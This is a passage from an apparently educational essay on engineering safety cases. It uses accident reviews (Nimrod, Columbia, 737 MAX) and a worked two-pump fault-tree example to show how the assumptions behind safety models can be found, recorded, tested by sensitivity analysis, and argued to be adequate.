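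Unlike Columbia, the Nimrod had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared it between April 2001 and March 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as adviser. It cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's verdict that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

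The assumption that the aircraft is safe differs from the ones about tiles and pilots, which were inputs to an analysis that could still have come out either way. It is the claim at the top of the safety case, so assuming it is like attaching to Goal 1 in the pump diagram an assumption element that repeats Goal 1. Haddon-Cave describes an attitude, not a sentence in the document. But engineers who already believe that an aircraft is safe will tend to look less hard for reasons why it is not, and the value of a hazard analysis depends on how hard they look.

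The 30 years of flying were some evidence of safety, but they could support only a limited claim. As an illustration, a fleet of 30 aircraft that each flew 500 hours a year would fly 450,000 hours in 30 years. If there were no fatal fires in that time, the formula for failure-free trials would let the operator claim, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of no more than 3.0/450,000, or 1 fire in 150,000 hours. For this fleet, that is one lost aircraft every ten years. The record would not support a stronger claim, and it would support this one only if the aircraft, their condition and their missions had stayed the same throughout.

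An aircraft can also be dangerous despite a record without fires. The fire needed leaking fuel and an exposed hot surface in the same place, which a fault tree would show as two events under an AND gate. If the surface is exposed on every flight, the aircraft is safe only as long as fuel doesn't reach it, and years of flying without a fire don't show what condition the pipe is in.

To argue that the Nimrod's hazard analysis was adequate, someone would have had to claim that the analysis had found every credible way for fuel to meet something hot enough to ignite it, whether or not that had ever happened. Defending that claim would have meant inspecting the fuel system and hot pipes of a real aircraft, compartment by compartment. Haddon-Cave thought the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and he told the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference that it had missed obvious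 risks.

The Ministry of Defence, and through it the crews, relied on the safety case. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the review criticised the ministry for accepting the case with little challenge, and both the ministry and QinetiQ for not asking "some intelligent questions". Haddon-Cave also blamed reorganisation and funding cuts at the ministry between 2000 and 2005. He described the underlying problem as a failure of leadership, culture and priorities, and many of his 84 recommendations aimed to clarify who was responsible for what. The safety case regime was also new. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the armed forces had introduced it only in 2002, when work on the Nimrod was already under way.

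### What people could have known

The assumption that failed is easy to identify after an accident, but beforehand it is one of a great many. The technical review of the 737 MAX described a certification process that produced "a large number of large documents" and focused on so many small details that people could miss the overall picture. A written defence of every assumption would have added to the documentation. Investigators study the assumptions that failed, so three accident reports cannot show how many unargued assumptions are harmless. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that the FAA's standards on pilot response had served the industry well for decades, and that US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years.

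It is fairest to judge these cases by what people could have found out at the time. Columbia is the clearest case. The limit of 3 cubic inches was on record before the launch, and the analysts had the size of the foam within three days, so they could have found the mismatch then just by comparing the two numbers.

The answer is less clear for the 737 MAX. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had warned in 2002 that the methods for validating human responses to failures needed improvement, and research on slow pilot reactions was available. But Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and extended it to low speeds in 2016, during development. The NTSB found that pilots had tried the new version in a simulator and left the hazard grade unchanged. The technical review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the low-speed change. Boeing had also recorded its assumptions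 on internal sheets, apart from the requirements they supported, and sent the FAA only a summary, so an FAA engineer could not easily have questioned them. Somebody could have seen the problem in advance, but probably only by combining information that different people held.

The Nimrod case is the hardest to judge. An inspector could have seen an exposed pipe, but Haddon-Cave called the risks obvious after a fire had revealed them.

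Writing the argument down would not necessarily have changed the decisions. In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, foam came off the tank of another shuttle and struck one of its boosters. NASA's managers wrote down a rationale for flying again, concluding that the foam was "not a safety-of-flight" issue, and accepted it at a meeting with little question. Linda Ham, who later chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, was there and raised no objection. On 21 January 2003, with Columbia in orbit, she wrote in an email, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Two shuttles had flown on that rationale by then. Her concern in the email was the rationale for the next launch.

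The engineers who wanted pictures of the wing also had plenty of doubts, which they put in emails and requests, but managers had the authority to refuse the requests. An adequacy argument might have made the refusal harder to defend, because a manager would have had to accept in writing a claim with no test behind it. The argument could not have removed the schedule pressure, and it would have needed a reader willing to reject it. The Board's chapter *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) suggests that few such readers existed, since the shuttle programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support" even when they had the tools to do better.

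Something similar may have been true at Boeing. The technical review found signs of undue pressure on the employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing's rules required them to try to resolve problems internally before involving the FAA's experts. An employee who doubted the 4-second assumption would have had reasons to keep quiet, whether or not anyone had defended it in writing.

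## How are a model's assumptions found and recorded?

Engineers have to notice that they are making an assumption before they can defend it. For NASA and Boeing, this would have been easy in the Columbia case, because the 3-cubic-inch limit was already on record. Engineers with a new model usually have no such record, so they have to go through the model and ask what must be true for its answer to hold. To show what to look for, the table sorts the assumptions behind the two-pump fault tree into seven kinds, with one example of each.

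| Kind | What the engineers take as true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nothing except the pumps can stop the cooling | Someone leaves a shared valve shut |
| Structure | One pump is enough, so the gate is an AND gate | On hot days the plant needs both |
| Independence | A's failure makes B's no more likely | One electrical supply feeds both |
| Data | Each pump fails on 1 demand in 1,000 | The figure comes from new pumps on a test rig |
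| Environment | The pump room stays dry | A pipe bursts in the next room |
| Human behaviour | The crew returns each pump to standby after testing it | A technician forgets |
| Conditions of use | The plant needs the pumps about ten times a year | The operator starts using pump A every day for other work, and it wears out |

The kinds of assumption overlap. A flood in the pump room, for example, is an environmental matter, but it also destroys independence because it stops both pumps. The overlap does little harm, since the list is meant to make people look for assumptions in seven places.

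Some kinds of assumption are much easier to see than others. The data assumption is a number printed on the tree. The only sign of the independence assumption is that two probabilities are multiplied together. A scope assumption leaves no sign, because a valve left out of the model doesn't appear on the tree. Structural assumptions are easy to see but also easy to take for granted. If the plant does need both pumps on hot days, the AND gate should be an OR gate, and on those days the cooling fails on about 1 demand in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000,000.

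### The assumptions log

An assumptions log is a table with one row for each assumption, which the safety team keeps up to date for as long as anyone relies on the model. To fill it in, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Take each event, gate and number in the model and ask what has to be true for it to be there.
2. Write the answer as a statement that could turn out to be false. "Pump data" is no use, but "the maker's pumps ran on water as dirty as ours" is.
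3. Add the reason for believing it.
4. Work out what happens to the model's answer if it is false.
5. Name a person who will check it, and an event that should make the team look at it again.

The "evidence assertions" described in *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012) help with the first step. These are the minimal statements that one can draw from the source data of an item of evidence. For the fault tree, a minimal statement would be that two independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, both happen with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. That is only arithmetic, while Goal 3 in the safety case is about the real pumps. An analyst who writes the two statements side by side can list the assumptions needed to get from the first to the second.

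A row for the independence assumption might read:

- **Assumption:** No single cause stops both pumps.
- **Where it enters:** The multiplication under the AND gate.
- **Reason:** The wiring diagram shows separate electrical supplies.
- **If false:** To be calculated.
- **Check:** An electrician traces the cables in the plant before start-up.
- **Look again when:** Anyone alters the electrical supply, or one cause stops both pumps during a test.

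There seems to be little published evidence on whether keeping a log improves a safety case. A log can fail to help, as when Boeing recorded its assumptions about pilots on internal sheets and the FAA received only a summary. People who rely on the model's answer need to see the entries that matter, which are hard to find in a long log unless someone has filled in the "If false" line.

### How much an assumption matters

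Sensitivity analysis fills in that line. The analyst changes an assumption, recalculates, and sees how far the answer moves.

For the independence assumption, suppose that a fraction β of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both pumps, and that the rest have nothing to do with each other. Let q be the probability that a pump fails on demand. The shared cause then strikes with probability βq and is enough to stop the cooling. Without it, both pumps have to fail separately, and each does so with probability (1 − β)q. Ignoring a tiny overlap,

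P(no cooling) = βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this gives

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 5.1 demands in 100,000. That is roughly 50 times the independent figure, and the shared cause accounts for 98 per cent of it. The target is 10 in 100,000. All the values of β below are illustrative.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Cooling fails on | Meets the target? |
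|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 demands in 100,000 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 1.1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 5.1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 10.1 in 100,000 | Just misses |
| 0.20 | 20.1 in 100,000 | No |

Each extra percentage point of β adds about 1 failure in 100,000 demands, ten times the original estimate. To meet the target, the engineers have to show that β is below about 0.1.

Analysts often change one assumption at a time, and this can mislead them. Doubling each pump's failure probability to 1 in 500 leaves the system within its target, and so does a β of 0.05. With both changes together the answer is

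0.05 × 0.002 + (0.95 × 0.002)² ≈ 0.000104,

and the system misses its target. An analyst who tested the two assumptions separately would have passed both.

The same arithmetic limits how many failures can come from causes left out of the tree. With β at 0.05, the pumps account for 5.1 of the 10 failures per 100,000 demands that the target allows, so the omitted causes can add at most 4.9, or about 1 failure in 20,000 demands. A crew that leaves the shared valve shut on 1 demand in 5,000 causes about four times that many. Engineers can't discover the valve from this calculation, but they can use it to work out how rare any omitted cause has to be.

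The plant cannot measure its own β because shared failures are too rare. At ten demands a year, a given pump fails about once in 100 years, and with a β of 0.05 both pumps fail together from a shared cause about once in 2,000 years. The analyst has to estimate β from data on other plants, or from what the two pumps have in common, such as their maker, their power supply and the crew that services them. The β of 0.05 that replaces independence is therefore also an assumption, although a critic can at least dispute a number.

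A fault tree can show a shared cause as one more event. Other kinds of dependence are harder to draw, such as a single repair crew that can work on only one pump at a time. According to *An integrated modelling framework for complex systems safety analysis*, traditional fault trees and event trees (which branch forward from a starting event) fail to capture dependencies between components and complex maintenance, among other things. The paper attributes their continued use to their robustness and familiarity, and to a lack of alternatives that can cope with large systems.

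Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna apply sensitivity analysis to the whole safety case. Before the case is issued, they look for possible discoveries that would badly damage confidence in its top claim, such as learning that an engineer, John Smith, cannot properly operate a certain device. If the analysis shows that this would be serious, somebody checks Smith's competence, and if he falls short, another engineer checks his work. They say the analysis often exposes obvious weaknesses in a project.

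### Comparing two models of one system

Sensitivity analysis works only on assumptions that somebody has already noticed. Engineers can find others by comparing models. In her doctoral thesis at York, *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence*, Sun (2012) defined a structured way to record the core data in a safety model. She also proposed a method for finding inconsistencies between models, to scrutinise any that might be inadequate, and designed patterns for arguing that a model is adequate.

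For the pumps, the record of the fault tree might list two events, with a definition, a probability and a source for each. The record of the failure modes and effects analysis might have an entry for every component, including the electrical supply, and give the effect of losing the supply as "both pumps stop". An engineer comparing the two would see that the fault tree's record does not include loss of the supply.

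Two analyses can also define the same event differently. In the fault tree, "pump A fails" may mean that the pump doesn't start, while the other analysis may also count a pump that starts and stops ten minutes later. The 1 in 1,000 would then cover only some of the failures that matter, though neither diagram would look wrong on its own.

A mismatch shows that at least one of the models is wrong or incomplete, though not which one. Agreement is weaker evidence, because analysts often build both models from the same drawings. If the drawings show two electrical supplies but an electrician has since connected both pumps to one, both models will contain the same mistake. Leong's later York thesis, *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment* (2018), gives a similar example of a fault tree that may depend on an interface diagram to establish that components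 are independent.

Sun evaluated her approach mainly through examples and case studies, and concluded that it was feasible and dealt with confidence in the evidence more explicitly and rigorously. Examples can show that a method is workable, but not how many mistakes it would catch on an industrial project where nobody knew the answers in advance.

### Working from a list of causes

Leong was interested in epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Analysts under time pressure tend to drop a possible cause when they have little evidence about it, and Leong wanted them to keep it on record until somebody could settle the matter. One example in the thesis, taken from earlier research, is the independence of events in a fault tree, which analysts often assume "for the purpose of simplicity" even though they know it may not hold.

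The method has three steps, which an analyst carries out alongside the usual safety assessment:

1. **Identify.** The analyst checks the model against a list of more than 300 possible causes in six groups: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. The entries range from corrosion and fatigue to ambiguous goals. For each link in the model, the analyst asks whether something on the list could also affect it.
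2. **Document.** The analyst records each doubt and scores it, once for how critical it would be and once for how much effort it would take to resolve. The scores help the team decide what to investigate first.
3. **Track.** The team decides who will collect information, how often they will report, and what discovery would oblige the team to act.

For the pumps, the word "maintenance" on the list might lead an analyst to think of the valve. This is a weak test of the list, because the reader already knows about the valve.

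Leong tried the method on a wheel brake fault tree from ARP 4761, an aerospace industry guide that works through the safety assessment of a fictitious aircraft. The event at the top of the tree is the loss of all wheel braking without a warning to the crew. Two computers command the normal brakes, and each has a probability of 0.00575 of failing during a five-hour flight. Multiplying the two probabilities, as in the pump calculation, gives the tree's figure of 0.000033 for the failure of both. The tree does include one shared cause of failure, a loss of electrical power to both computers.

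One entry in the list suggested faulty logic, so Leong asked whether anything besides the power supply could stop the computers from commanding the brakes. An unintended message from another component might do so. Leong proposes that communications engineers study the documents describing these messages and report at a weekly safety meeting. Under this plan, the project manager must decide on a different approach if a month passes without any data. Leong's other doubt about this tree was whether a pilot with an obstructed view might be slow to brake.

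Leong did not calculate the effect of a bad message on the tree's figures. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of each computer's failures come from shared causes, such as a message that confuses both. Both computers would then fail on about 3.2 flights in 10,000, nearly ten times the tree's figure. Because the original figures left no margin, the probability of losing all braking would rise to nearly four times the example's limit of 5 in 10 million.

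The aircraft does not exist, so nobody can check whether Leong's doubts about its brakes were justified. Leong also applied the method to a railway accident in China and found four uncertainties missing from the published analysis. Following up one of them could plausibly have uncovered the signalling error that caused the accident. But Leong chose an accident whose cause was already known. An analyst who did not know the cause would have had less reason to single out the relevant entry among the 300.

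### What practitioners thought of it

Leong interviewed seven safety specialists from Singapore's air force and defence agency, all with at least five years' experience, and showed them the railway example. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.4 for the statement that analysts already manage this kind of uncertainty well. Most strongly agreed that the list could help them spot uncertainties they might overlook. They were divided on whether the effort was practical, with an average of 3, and the most experienced were the most sceptical. The main complaint was that analysts don't have time to go through 300 entries. Leong acknowledged that seven people are too few for firm conclusions, and that people may agree with statements to please the interviewer.

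Their comments were more informative than the scores. A recurring blind spot was the assumption that people will do what the designers intended, which is close to what Boeing assumed about pilots. Some also saw no need to rank uncertainties, because their organisations already expected them to eliminate or reduce every safety concern as soon as they identified it. Leong replied that this expectation may lead analysts to discard, without quite realising it, doubtful causes that they lack the evidence to resolve. Similarly, people could avoid recording assumptions in a log if management insists on closing every entry.

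The air force had begun to adapt the method when Leong wrote. Staff cut the list to 17 factors for one engineering test, which made it more practical. Leong recognised that cutting the list in advance also limits what it can prompt people to think of. The air force planned to review the shorter list after three months and the scoring after a year, so the thesis does not show whether either caught anything. Practitioners' opinions support Leong's method, while Sun's abstract reports no such support for hers. Neither thesis reports how many real errors its method found in use.

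### Assumptions that nobody lists

None of these methods can guarantee a complete list. Leong accepted that the list of causes could never cover every field and would need regular updating. Some of the specialists said they trusted their assessments because they had "done their best with what they know", which is reasonable but doesn't address gaps in their knowledge.

The hardest assumptions to find are probably the ones that everybody regards as facts. If NASA's engineers had kept an assumptions log, they might not have listed their belief that no large piece of debris could hit the shuttle, because people log only what they think could be false. Comparing two models would not have exposed the belief if the builders of both shared it.

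People with different knowledge can sometimes notice assumptions that the analyst has missed. A maintenance technician may know that the valve sticks, or that the crew services both pumps on the same morning with the same tin of grease, while the analyst may never have visited the plant. Surprises in operation are also useful. If a pump stops for a reason that the fault tree doesn't include, the analyst should ask what else is missing, even if the plant was never in danger.

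The team can also roughly estimate how many assumptions it has missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two analysts go through the pump tree separately. One lists 20 assumptions and the other lists 15, and 10 of them appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's assumptions. If the second analyst also found half of all the assumptions, there are 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about 5 are still missing.

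This estimate is correct only if the analysts overlook things independently. Two engineers with the same training, working from the same drawings, will tend to miss the same assumptions. Their lists will then overlap more than independent lists would, and the real number missing will be higher than 5.

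## What does an argument for a model's adequacy say?

An assessor can't tell from a list of assumptions alone whether the pump tree is good enough. Somebody has to argue from the list to that conclusion. Lisagor (2010) argues in *Failure Logic Modelling* that this justification has to be a crucial part of the safety case, because the assessment results used as evidence there are only as sound as the model. Any safety assessment model is, in Lisagor's view, in essence a hypothesis of the safety engineers that nobody can ever fully and formally validate.

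The pump tree is a hypothesis of this kind, and a model adequacy argument would give the reasons for relying on it. In Toulmin's scheme, this argument is the backing. It has its own claims and data, so a critic can question it in the same way as the argument it supports.

### Trust that comes from experience

Engineers have drawn fault trees since the 1960s. Lisagor, Sun and Kelly pointed out in *The Illusion of Method* (2010) that people trust fault trees partly because of this long experience, which newer model-based techniques lack.

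Lisagor's thesis is about a family of these newer techniques, called failure logic modelling. The analyst describes how each component can fail and how it passes on failures from its neighbours, then joins these descriptions to follow the system's layout, instead of drawing a tree for the whole system. A program then searches for every combination of failures, up to a chosen size, that leads to the accident.

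Lisagor tried this on an aircraft's wheel brakes. The program listed 49 combinations of up to three failures that could make the brakes come on by themselves: 6 single failures, 10 pairs and 33 groups of three. A reader can understand the pump tree at a glance, but can't tell which combinations are missing by reading 49 lines.

Some of the assumptions behind such a list come from the programming. In the tool Lisagor used, an analyst can record a component's possible failures as separate yes-or-no items or as alternatives to one another. Recording them as alternatives is more efficient, but Lisagor noted that it assumes a component never has two of those failures at once. Lisagor used alternatives for the brakes. This was probably harmless, since the pressure in a pipe can't be too high and too low at the same time, but it is an assumption about hydraulics made to simplify a program, and a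 reader can't see it in the 49 combinations.

Long experience with a method is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns the method in general and not the particular model being assessed. The pump tree, for example, uses a well-tried method correctly but still omits the valve.

### Method, process and people

Lisagor, Sun and Kelly set out an argument that an engineer might give for a model. It has three claims, which for the pumps would be as follows:

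- **Method:** Fault tree analysis is well defined and suits a cooling system with two standby pumps.
- **Process:** The analyst followed the method's steps, and a colleague reviewed the result.
- **People:** Both of them have the training and experience for the work.

They considered this argument weak unless it also cites and justifies the modelling assumptions. In the pump example, all three claims are true of the tree that leaves out the valve. The claims would also be true if the analyst had assumed that a fifth of the pumps' failures have a shared cause, in which case the system would miss its target. The argument supports both trees equally well, so it can't help an assessor choose between them.

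In their survey of argument patterns, *Assurance of System Safety*, Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) distinguish between product-based and process-based arguments. A product-based argument concerns the system itself, with a claim such as "this system is free of this hazard". A process-based argument concerns how people made the system, for instance whether they complied with a standard. Claims about method, process and people are all process-based. An adequacy argument also needs product-based claims about the particular tree and plant.

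The process claims are still worth checking, because an assessor learns more from finding that one is false than from finding that one is true. If the analyst had never drawn a fault tree before, the assessor would have good reason to send the tree back without looking for the valve.

### False reassurances

*The Illusion of Method* also warned against false reassurances, such as the idea that a safety model is valid because it was built from the design model, the engineers' own description of the system. Building it this way rules out copying errors and keeps the two models consistent, but a design model describes how the parts work together when nothing has failed, and failures can take other routes. In Lisagor's brakes, a loss of pressure travels from the pumps towards the wheels, while a leak generally takes effect in the opposite direction. A leak at one pump can also empty the accumulator,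 a reserve store of pressure. An analyst who followed only the normal direction of flow would miss this. A safety model taken from the design also inherits the design's mistakes, such as out-of-date drawings.

Other common reassurances have similar weaknesses. Engineers may trust a tree more because a program generated it. The program avoids the error of leaving out a combination of two failures when the analyst has described both. But if nobody has described the shared supply, the program will multiply the two pump figures, just as the analyst did.

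They may also say that they ran the model and it behaved as expected. Lisagor's tool allows this check by letting the user trigger a few failures and watch on screen whether the brakes still work. This is good for catching slips, but the expectations usually come from the person who built the model, and someone who forgot the valve when drawing the tree won't expect it to matter in the simulation. The check is stronger if the expectation comes from someone else, such as a maintenance technician, or from the record of a real incident.

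Using a method that a standard recommends does not guarantee that the model is adequate either. Boeing's assumptions about pilots agreed with the FAA's guidance, but the review team found no studies supporting the reaction times. A standard can recommend fault trees for a type of system, but it is written without examining the particular system being modelled.

### Patterns for the argument

Kelly and McDermid noticed that engineers often argue for safety in the same way from one case to the next, and in *Safety Case Patterns* they proposed recording successful arguments for reuse. A pattern is an argument with blanks that the engineer fills in for a particular system.

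Many patterns argue from the model's results without justifying the model itself. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) offers one for fault trees and two other methods of hazard analysis. For a fault tree, the engineer takes each combination of failures that is likely enough to matter and argues that a design change has removed it or made it rare enough. The engineer supports this by showing that the team wrote the right requirements for the change, built it and tested it.

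In the example, a train departs with its doors open because an optical encoder and some infrared sensors have failed, and the change is to fit more robust sensors. Eighteen master's students in six groups tried an early version of the pattern, and four of the groups could use it directly.

Gleirscher and Carlan said that the adequacy of the evidence was outside their scope, and they left out common-cause failures for simplicity. An engineer applying their pattern to the pumps would identify the combination "A fails and B fails", then improve and test the pumps without considering the valve. For the train, an engineer could fit excellent sensors without asking whether ice might blind them all at once.

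Sun designed her patterns for justifying the model itself. She saw a need for them because safety cases often treat safety models as important evidence, yet engineers had too little guidance on evaluating them. She meant the patterns to "guide and inspire" the justification, which seems the right aim. A pattern can remind an engineer to discuss shared causes of failure, but someone who knows the plant has to supply the content. Gleirscher and Kugele found little research on whether patterns of any kind improve safety claims.

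### How biologists argue for their simulations

Some of the most detailed published adequacy arguments come from biology, where researchers have used safety-case notation to defend computer simulations. Alden, Andrews and colleagues (2015), in *Using argument notation to engineer biological simulations with increased confidence*, used it to defend a model of Peyer's patches, small immune organs in the gut. The model simulates individual cells moving through the gut of a mouse embryo and gathering into clusters. In the laboratory, cells behave differently near a developing cluster, and the team wanted hypotheses about why.

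The claim at the top is "our model is an adequate representation of the biology". The team first defined "adequate representation" and stated the model's purpose, then divided the claim into four:

- The biological data behind the model are adequate.
- The simplifications are appropriate.
- The simulated cells move as real ones do in the laboratory.
- They form clusters as real ones do.

The model simplifies the chemical signals that draw the cells together. It has one signalling molecule and one receptor, while biologists generally believe that three molecules act through two receptors on the cells. The team defended this simplification with published experiments in which blocking one receptor significantly changed the clusters and blocking the other did not. This is a good way to defend an assumption, because it explains why the missing part should make little difference to the result that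 matters.

Their evidence about movement is weaker. A standard statistical test found no significant difference between the simulated and real cells, which the team took as support for the claim that the two behave alike. But a test can also find no difference because there are too few data, just as thirty years without a double pump failure prove little about the pump tree. The team could have strengthened the claim by stating the smallest difference the test was likely to detect.

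When Alden and colleagues built their simulation, nobody had measurements of real clusters to compare with the simulated ones. They marked their claim about the clusters with a white diamond, the symbol for a claim without support, so readers can see that they do not claim a quantitative match. They noted that the standard is stricter in a safety case, where every claim eventually needs evidence. Their leniency makes sense for a model used to suggest experiments, because the experiments will expose a bad suggestion. The pump tree, however, could not support the safety of the plant if its claim about shared causes had a white diamond. An engineer could still use the symbol in drafts to show what is missing.

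*Potential and Challenges of Assurance Cases for Simulation Validation* (Wilsdorf, Zschaler and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a whole simulation study. Its 13 patterns cover everything from the research question to running the experiments. Under the pattern for assumptions, an engineer can defend an assumption by showing that experts agreed to it, testing how much it affects the result, or citing earlier work that supports it.

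Justifications for an assumption can differ a good deal in strength. The assumption that the pumps fail independently could be supported by a signed note from two reliability engineers, by a reference to other safety cases that made the same assumption, or by the sensitivity calculation, which showed that the system misses its target if about a tenth of the failures have a shared cause. Only the calculation lets the assessor see how wrong the assumption can be, and somebody still has to show that the real plant is within that limit.

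Wilsdorf and colleagues tested their patterns on a study of how cells take in a receptor from their surface. They cite one experimental paper from 2006 to show that the research question is open, to supply data the model must reproduce, and to defend a simplification. If the measurements in that paper were wrong, all three supports would weaken. The study does not rest on the 2006 paper alone, because two other papers report the same behaviour and the model also reproduced the results of a different experiment not used to build it. But each part of the study has separate diagrams, and a reader has to compare them to notice that the same paper is used repeatedly. Wilsdorf and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical arguments make it hard to link one part to another, don't show how a model changed over time, and take significant extra effort to write.

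Software might eventually help with both the links and the effort. *Trustworthy agent-based simulation* describes a plan for arguments that software can analyse, but reports only an initial proof of concept. *Building confidence in quantitative systems pharmacology models* advises researchers to argue that a simulated experiment is necessary and correctly designed before they run it. For the pumps, this would mean agreeing on what the tree has to show before anyone sees its result.

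Alden and colleagues worried that their own approach, by giving a detailed rationale, might make other researchers less willing to challenge the results. The worry applies at least as much to safety cases, whose readers may be short of time.

### The argument for the two pumps

Nobody could defend the original pump tree in this way, because the shut valve alone causes 20 failures in 100,000 demands, twice what the target allows. Suppose the operator fits an alarm that catches 19 out of 20 cases where the valve is left shut by mistake. The analyst redraws the tree with five causes under an OR gate, so any one of them is enough to stop the cooling. The figures are illustrative, and each is meant as an upper limit.

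| Cause of lost cooling | Failures in 100,000 demands, at most |
|---|---|
| One cause stops both pumps | 7.5 |
| Both pumps fail separately | 0.2 |
| Valve left shut and the alarm misses it | 1.0 |
| Water tank empty | 0.5 |
| Start signal never reaches the pumps | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **9.7** |
| **Target** | **10** |

Given the pump figures, each pump could fail on 1.5 demands in 1,000, which is 50% more than before. β, the share of failures with a common cause, is still 0.05, so common causes contribute 0.05 × 0.0015, or 7.5 in 100,000. Separate failures contribute (0.95 × 0.0015)², or about 0.2 in 100,000.

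The adequacy argument has one main claim and five supporting claims:

- **Main claim:** The revised tree is adequate for showing that this plant loses its cooling on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.
  - **Claim 1 (scope):** Every credible cause of lost cooling is in the tree or is too rare to matter.
  - **Claim 2 (structure):** The gates match how the plant works.
  - **Claim 3 (data):** In this plant, each pump fails on no more than 1.5 demands in 1,000.
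  - **Claim 4 (shared causes):** No more than 5 per cent of a pump's failures come from a cause that stops both pumps.
  - **Claim 5 (remaining errors):** Any errors still in the tree are too small to change the decision.

**Scope.** Two people can walk through the plant with the drawings, one following the water from the tank to the plant and the other following the start signal from the sensor to the motors. They list everything that either path depends on, and the analyst checks that the tree covers it. The analyst can also collect reports of lost cooling at similar plants and check whether the tree has an event for each. A single report with no matching event, such as weed blocking the water intake, defeats the claim unless the engineers can show that the same thing couldn't happen at this plant or would be extremely rare.

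**Structure.** The OR gate is easy to defend, because the plant plainly has no cooling if it lacks either water or a start signal. The AND gate beneath it, which joins the separate failures of the two pumps, is right only if one pump can cool the plant alone. The safety case includes a cooling test on each pump, but a test run in March is weak evidence for August. Suppose the plant needs both pumps on 1 demand in 100, when the weather is hottest. The chance that at least one pump fails is about 2.9 in 1,000, so hot days add about 2.9 failures per 100,000 demands. That raises the total to 12.6, which misses the target. The evidence has to be a test in hot weather, or a calculation for the hottest day that the engineers have checked against a test.

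**Data.** By the formula for failure-free trials, 2,000 starts without a failure support, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure probability of at most 1.5 in 1,000 per start. A manufacturer can run that many starts, but the engineers still have to argue that the results apply to this plant. A pump on a test rig may start every few minutes, while one in the plant stands idle for about five weeks between demands, long enough for its seals to dry or its bearings to rust. If that makes the pumps much less reliable, the manufacturer's figure doesn't apply to the plant and the claim fails.

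Monthly tests at the plant could show that the manufacturer's figure of 1.5 failures in 1,000 starts is badly wrong. Two pumps tested every month make 144 starts in six years, and if they failed on 1 start in 50, the chance of at least one failure in that time would be about 95 per cent. But the tests couldn't confirm the figure, since 2,000 starts would take 83 years. The engineers need other reasons to believe that it is about right.

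**Shared causes.** When the tree contained only the pumps, a β below about 0.1 was enough. Now the valve, the tank and the start signal take up part of the allowance, and the pumps may fail more often than before, so the limit drops to about 0.05. The engineers can argue from the design. An electrician has traced two separate supplies, the pumps stand in separate rooms, and different technicians service them on different days. These facts rule out particular shared causes but don't give a value for β.

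To estimate how often pump B fails when pump A has failed, the engineers can search the records of similar plants for every time A failed on demand and check whether B failed too. If B worked in all of 59 such cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 time in 20 when A has failed, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If B failed once, they need 93 cases. A given pump fails only about once in a century, so collecting 59 failures of A would take 300 plants about 20 years.

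Even a record that shows no shared failures could mislead, because a clerk may have entered one shared failure as two unrelated ones, or because the other plants may keep their pumps further apart than this one does. The claim would also fail if the engineers found that both pumps here share something that pumps elsewhere usually don't, such as a control cabinet.

**Remaining errors.** The table combines the upper limits, so the engineers have avoided the mistake of testing one assumption at a time. But the total is 9.7 in 100,000 and the target is 10 in 100,000, which leaves only 0.3 in 100,000 for anything they have overlooked. A missing cause that stopped the cooling on 1 demand in 330,000 would use that up. A walk through the plant cannot rule out something so rare, and thirty years of operation would almost certainly not reveal it. An assessor should reject this claim as it stands, even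 though every number in the table meets the target.

The operator could create more room for missing causes by replacing pump B with a diesel pump from another maker, which would share fewer weaknesses with pump A. If β fell to 0.02, the total would drop to about 5.2, and the tree could be missing causes that occur on up to 1 demand in 21,000. That would make claim 5 much easier to defend but claim 4 harder. To show a β of 0.02 from records alone, the engineers would need 149 failures of pump A without a shared one, and fewer plants have that mixture of pumps. They would have to rely more on the design argument, and the assessor would have to decide how far to trust it.

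## Where does the justification stop?

An assessor can doubt the adequacy argument for the pumps as easily as the fault tree it defends. Claim 3 is that each pump in this plant fails on no more than 1.5 demands in 1,000, and its main evidence is the manufacturer's 2,000 starts without a failure. But the manufacturer's pumps, unlike the plant's, did not stand idle for five weeks at a time. The engineers might reply with a specialist's report that five weeks is too short for rust to matter, but its conclusion depends on the plant's water being no saltier than the specialist's samples. A laboratory can check the water, but an assessor can also doubt the accuracy of the laboratory's instruments.

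If every justification needs its own justification, the result is what philosophers call a regress. Nobody can finish an endless argument, and a circular argument supports nothing, so safety engineers must eventually rely on something they have not argued for. They disagree about where that should happen.

The doubt about idle pumps is a good test of their proposals because the revised tree leaves so little room for error. If the other figures stay the same, the system misses its target once each pump fails on more than about 1.56 demands in 1,000. A rise of 4 per cent is enough. (All the pump figures here are illustrative.)

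### A separate argument for confidence

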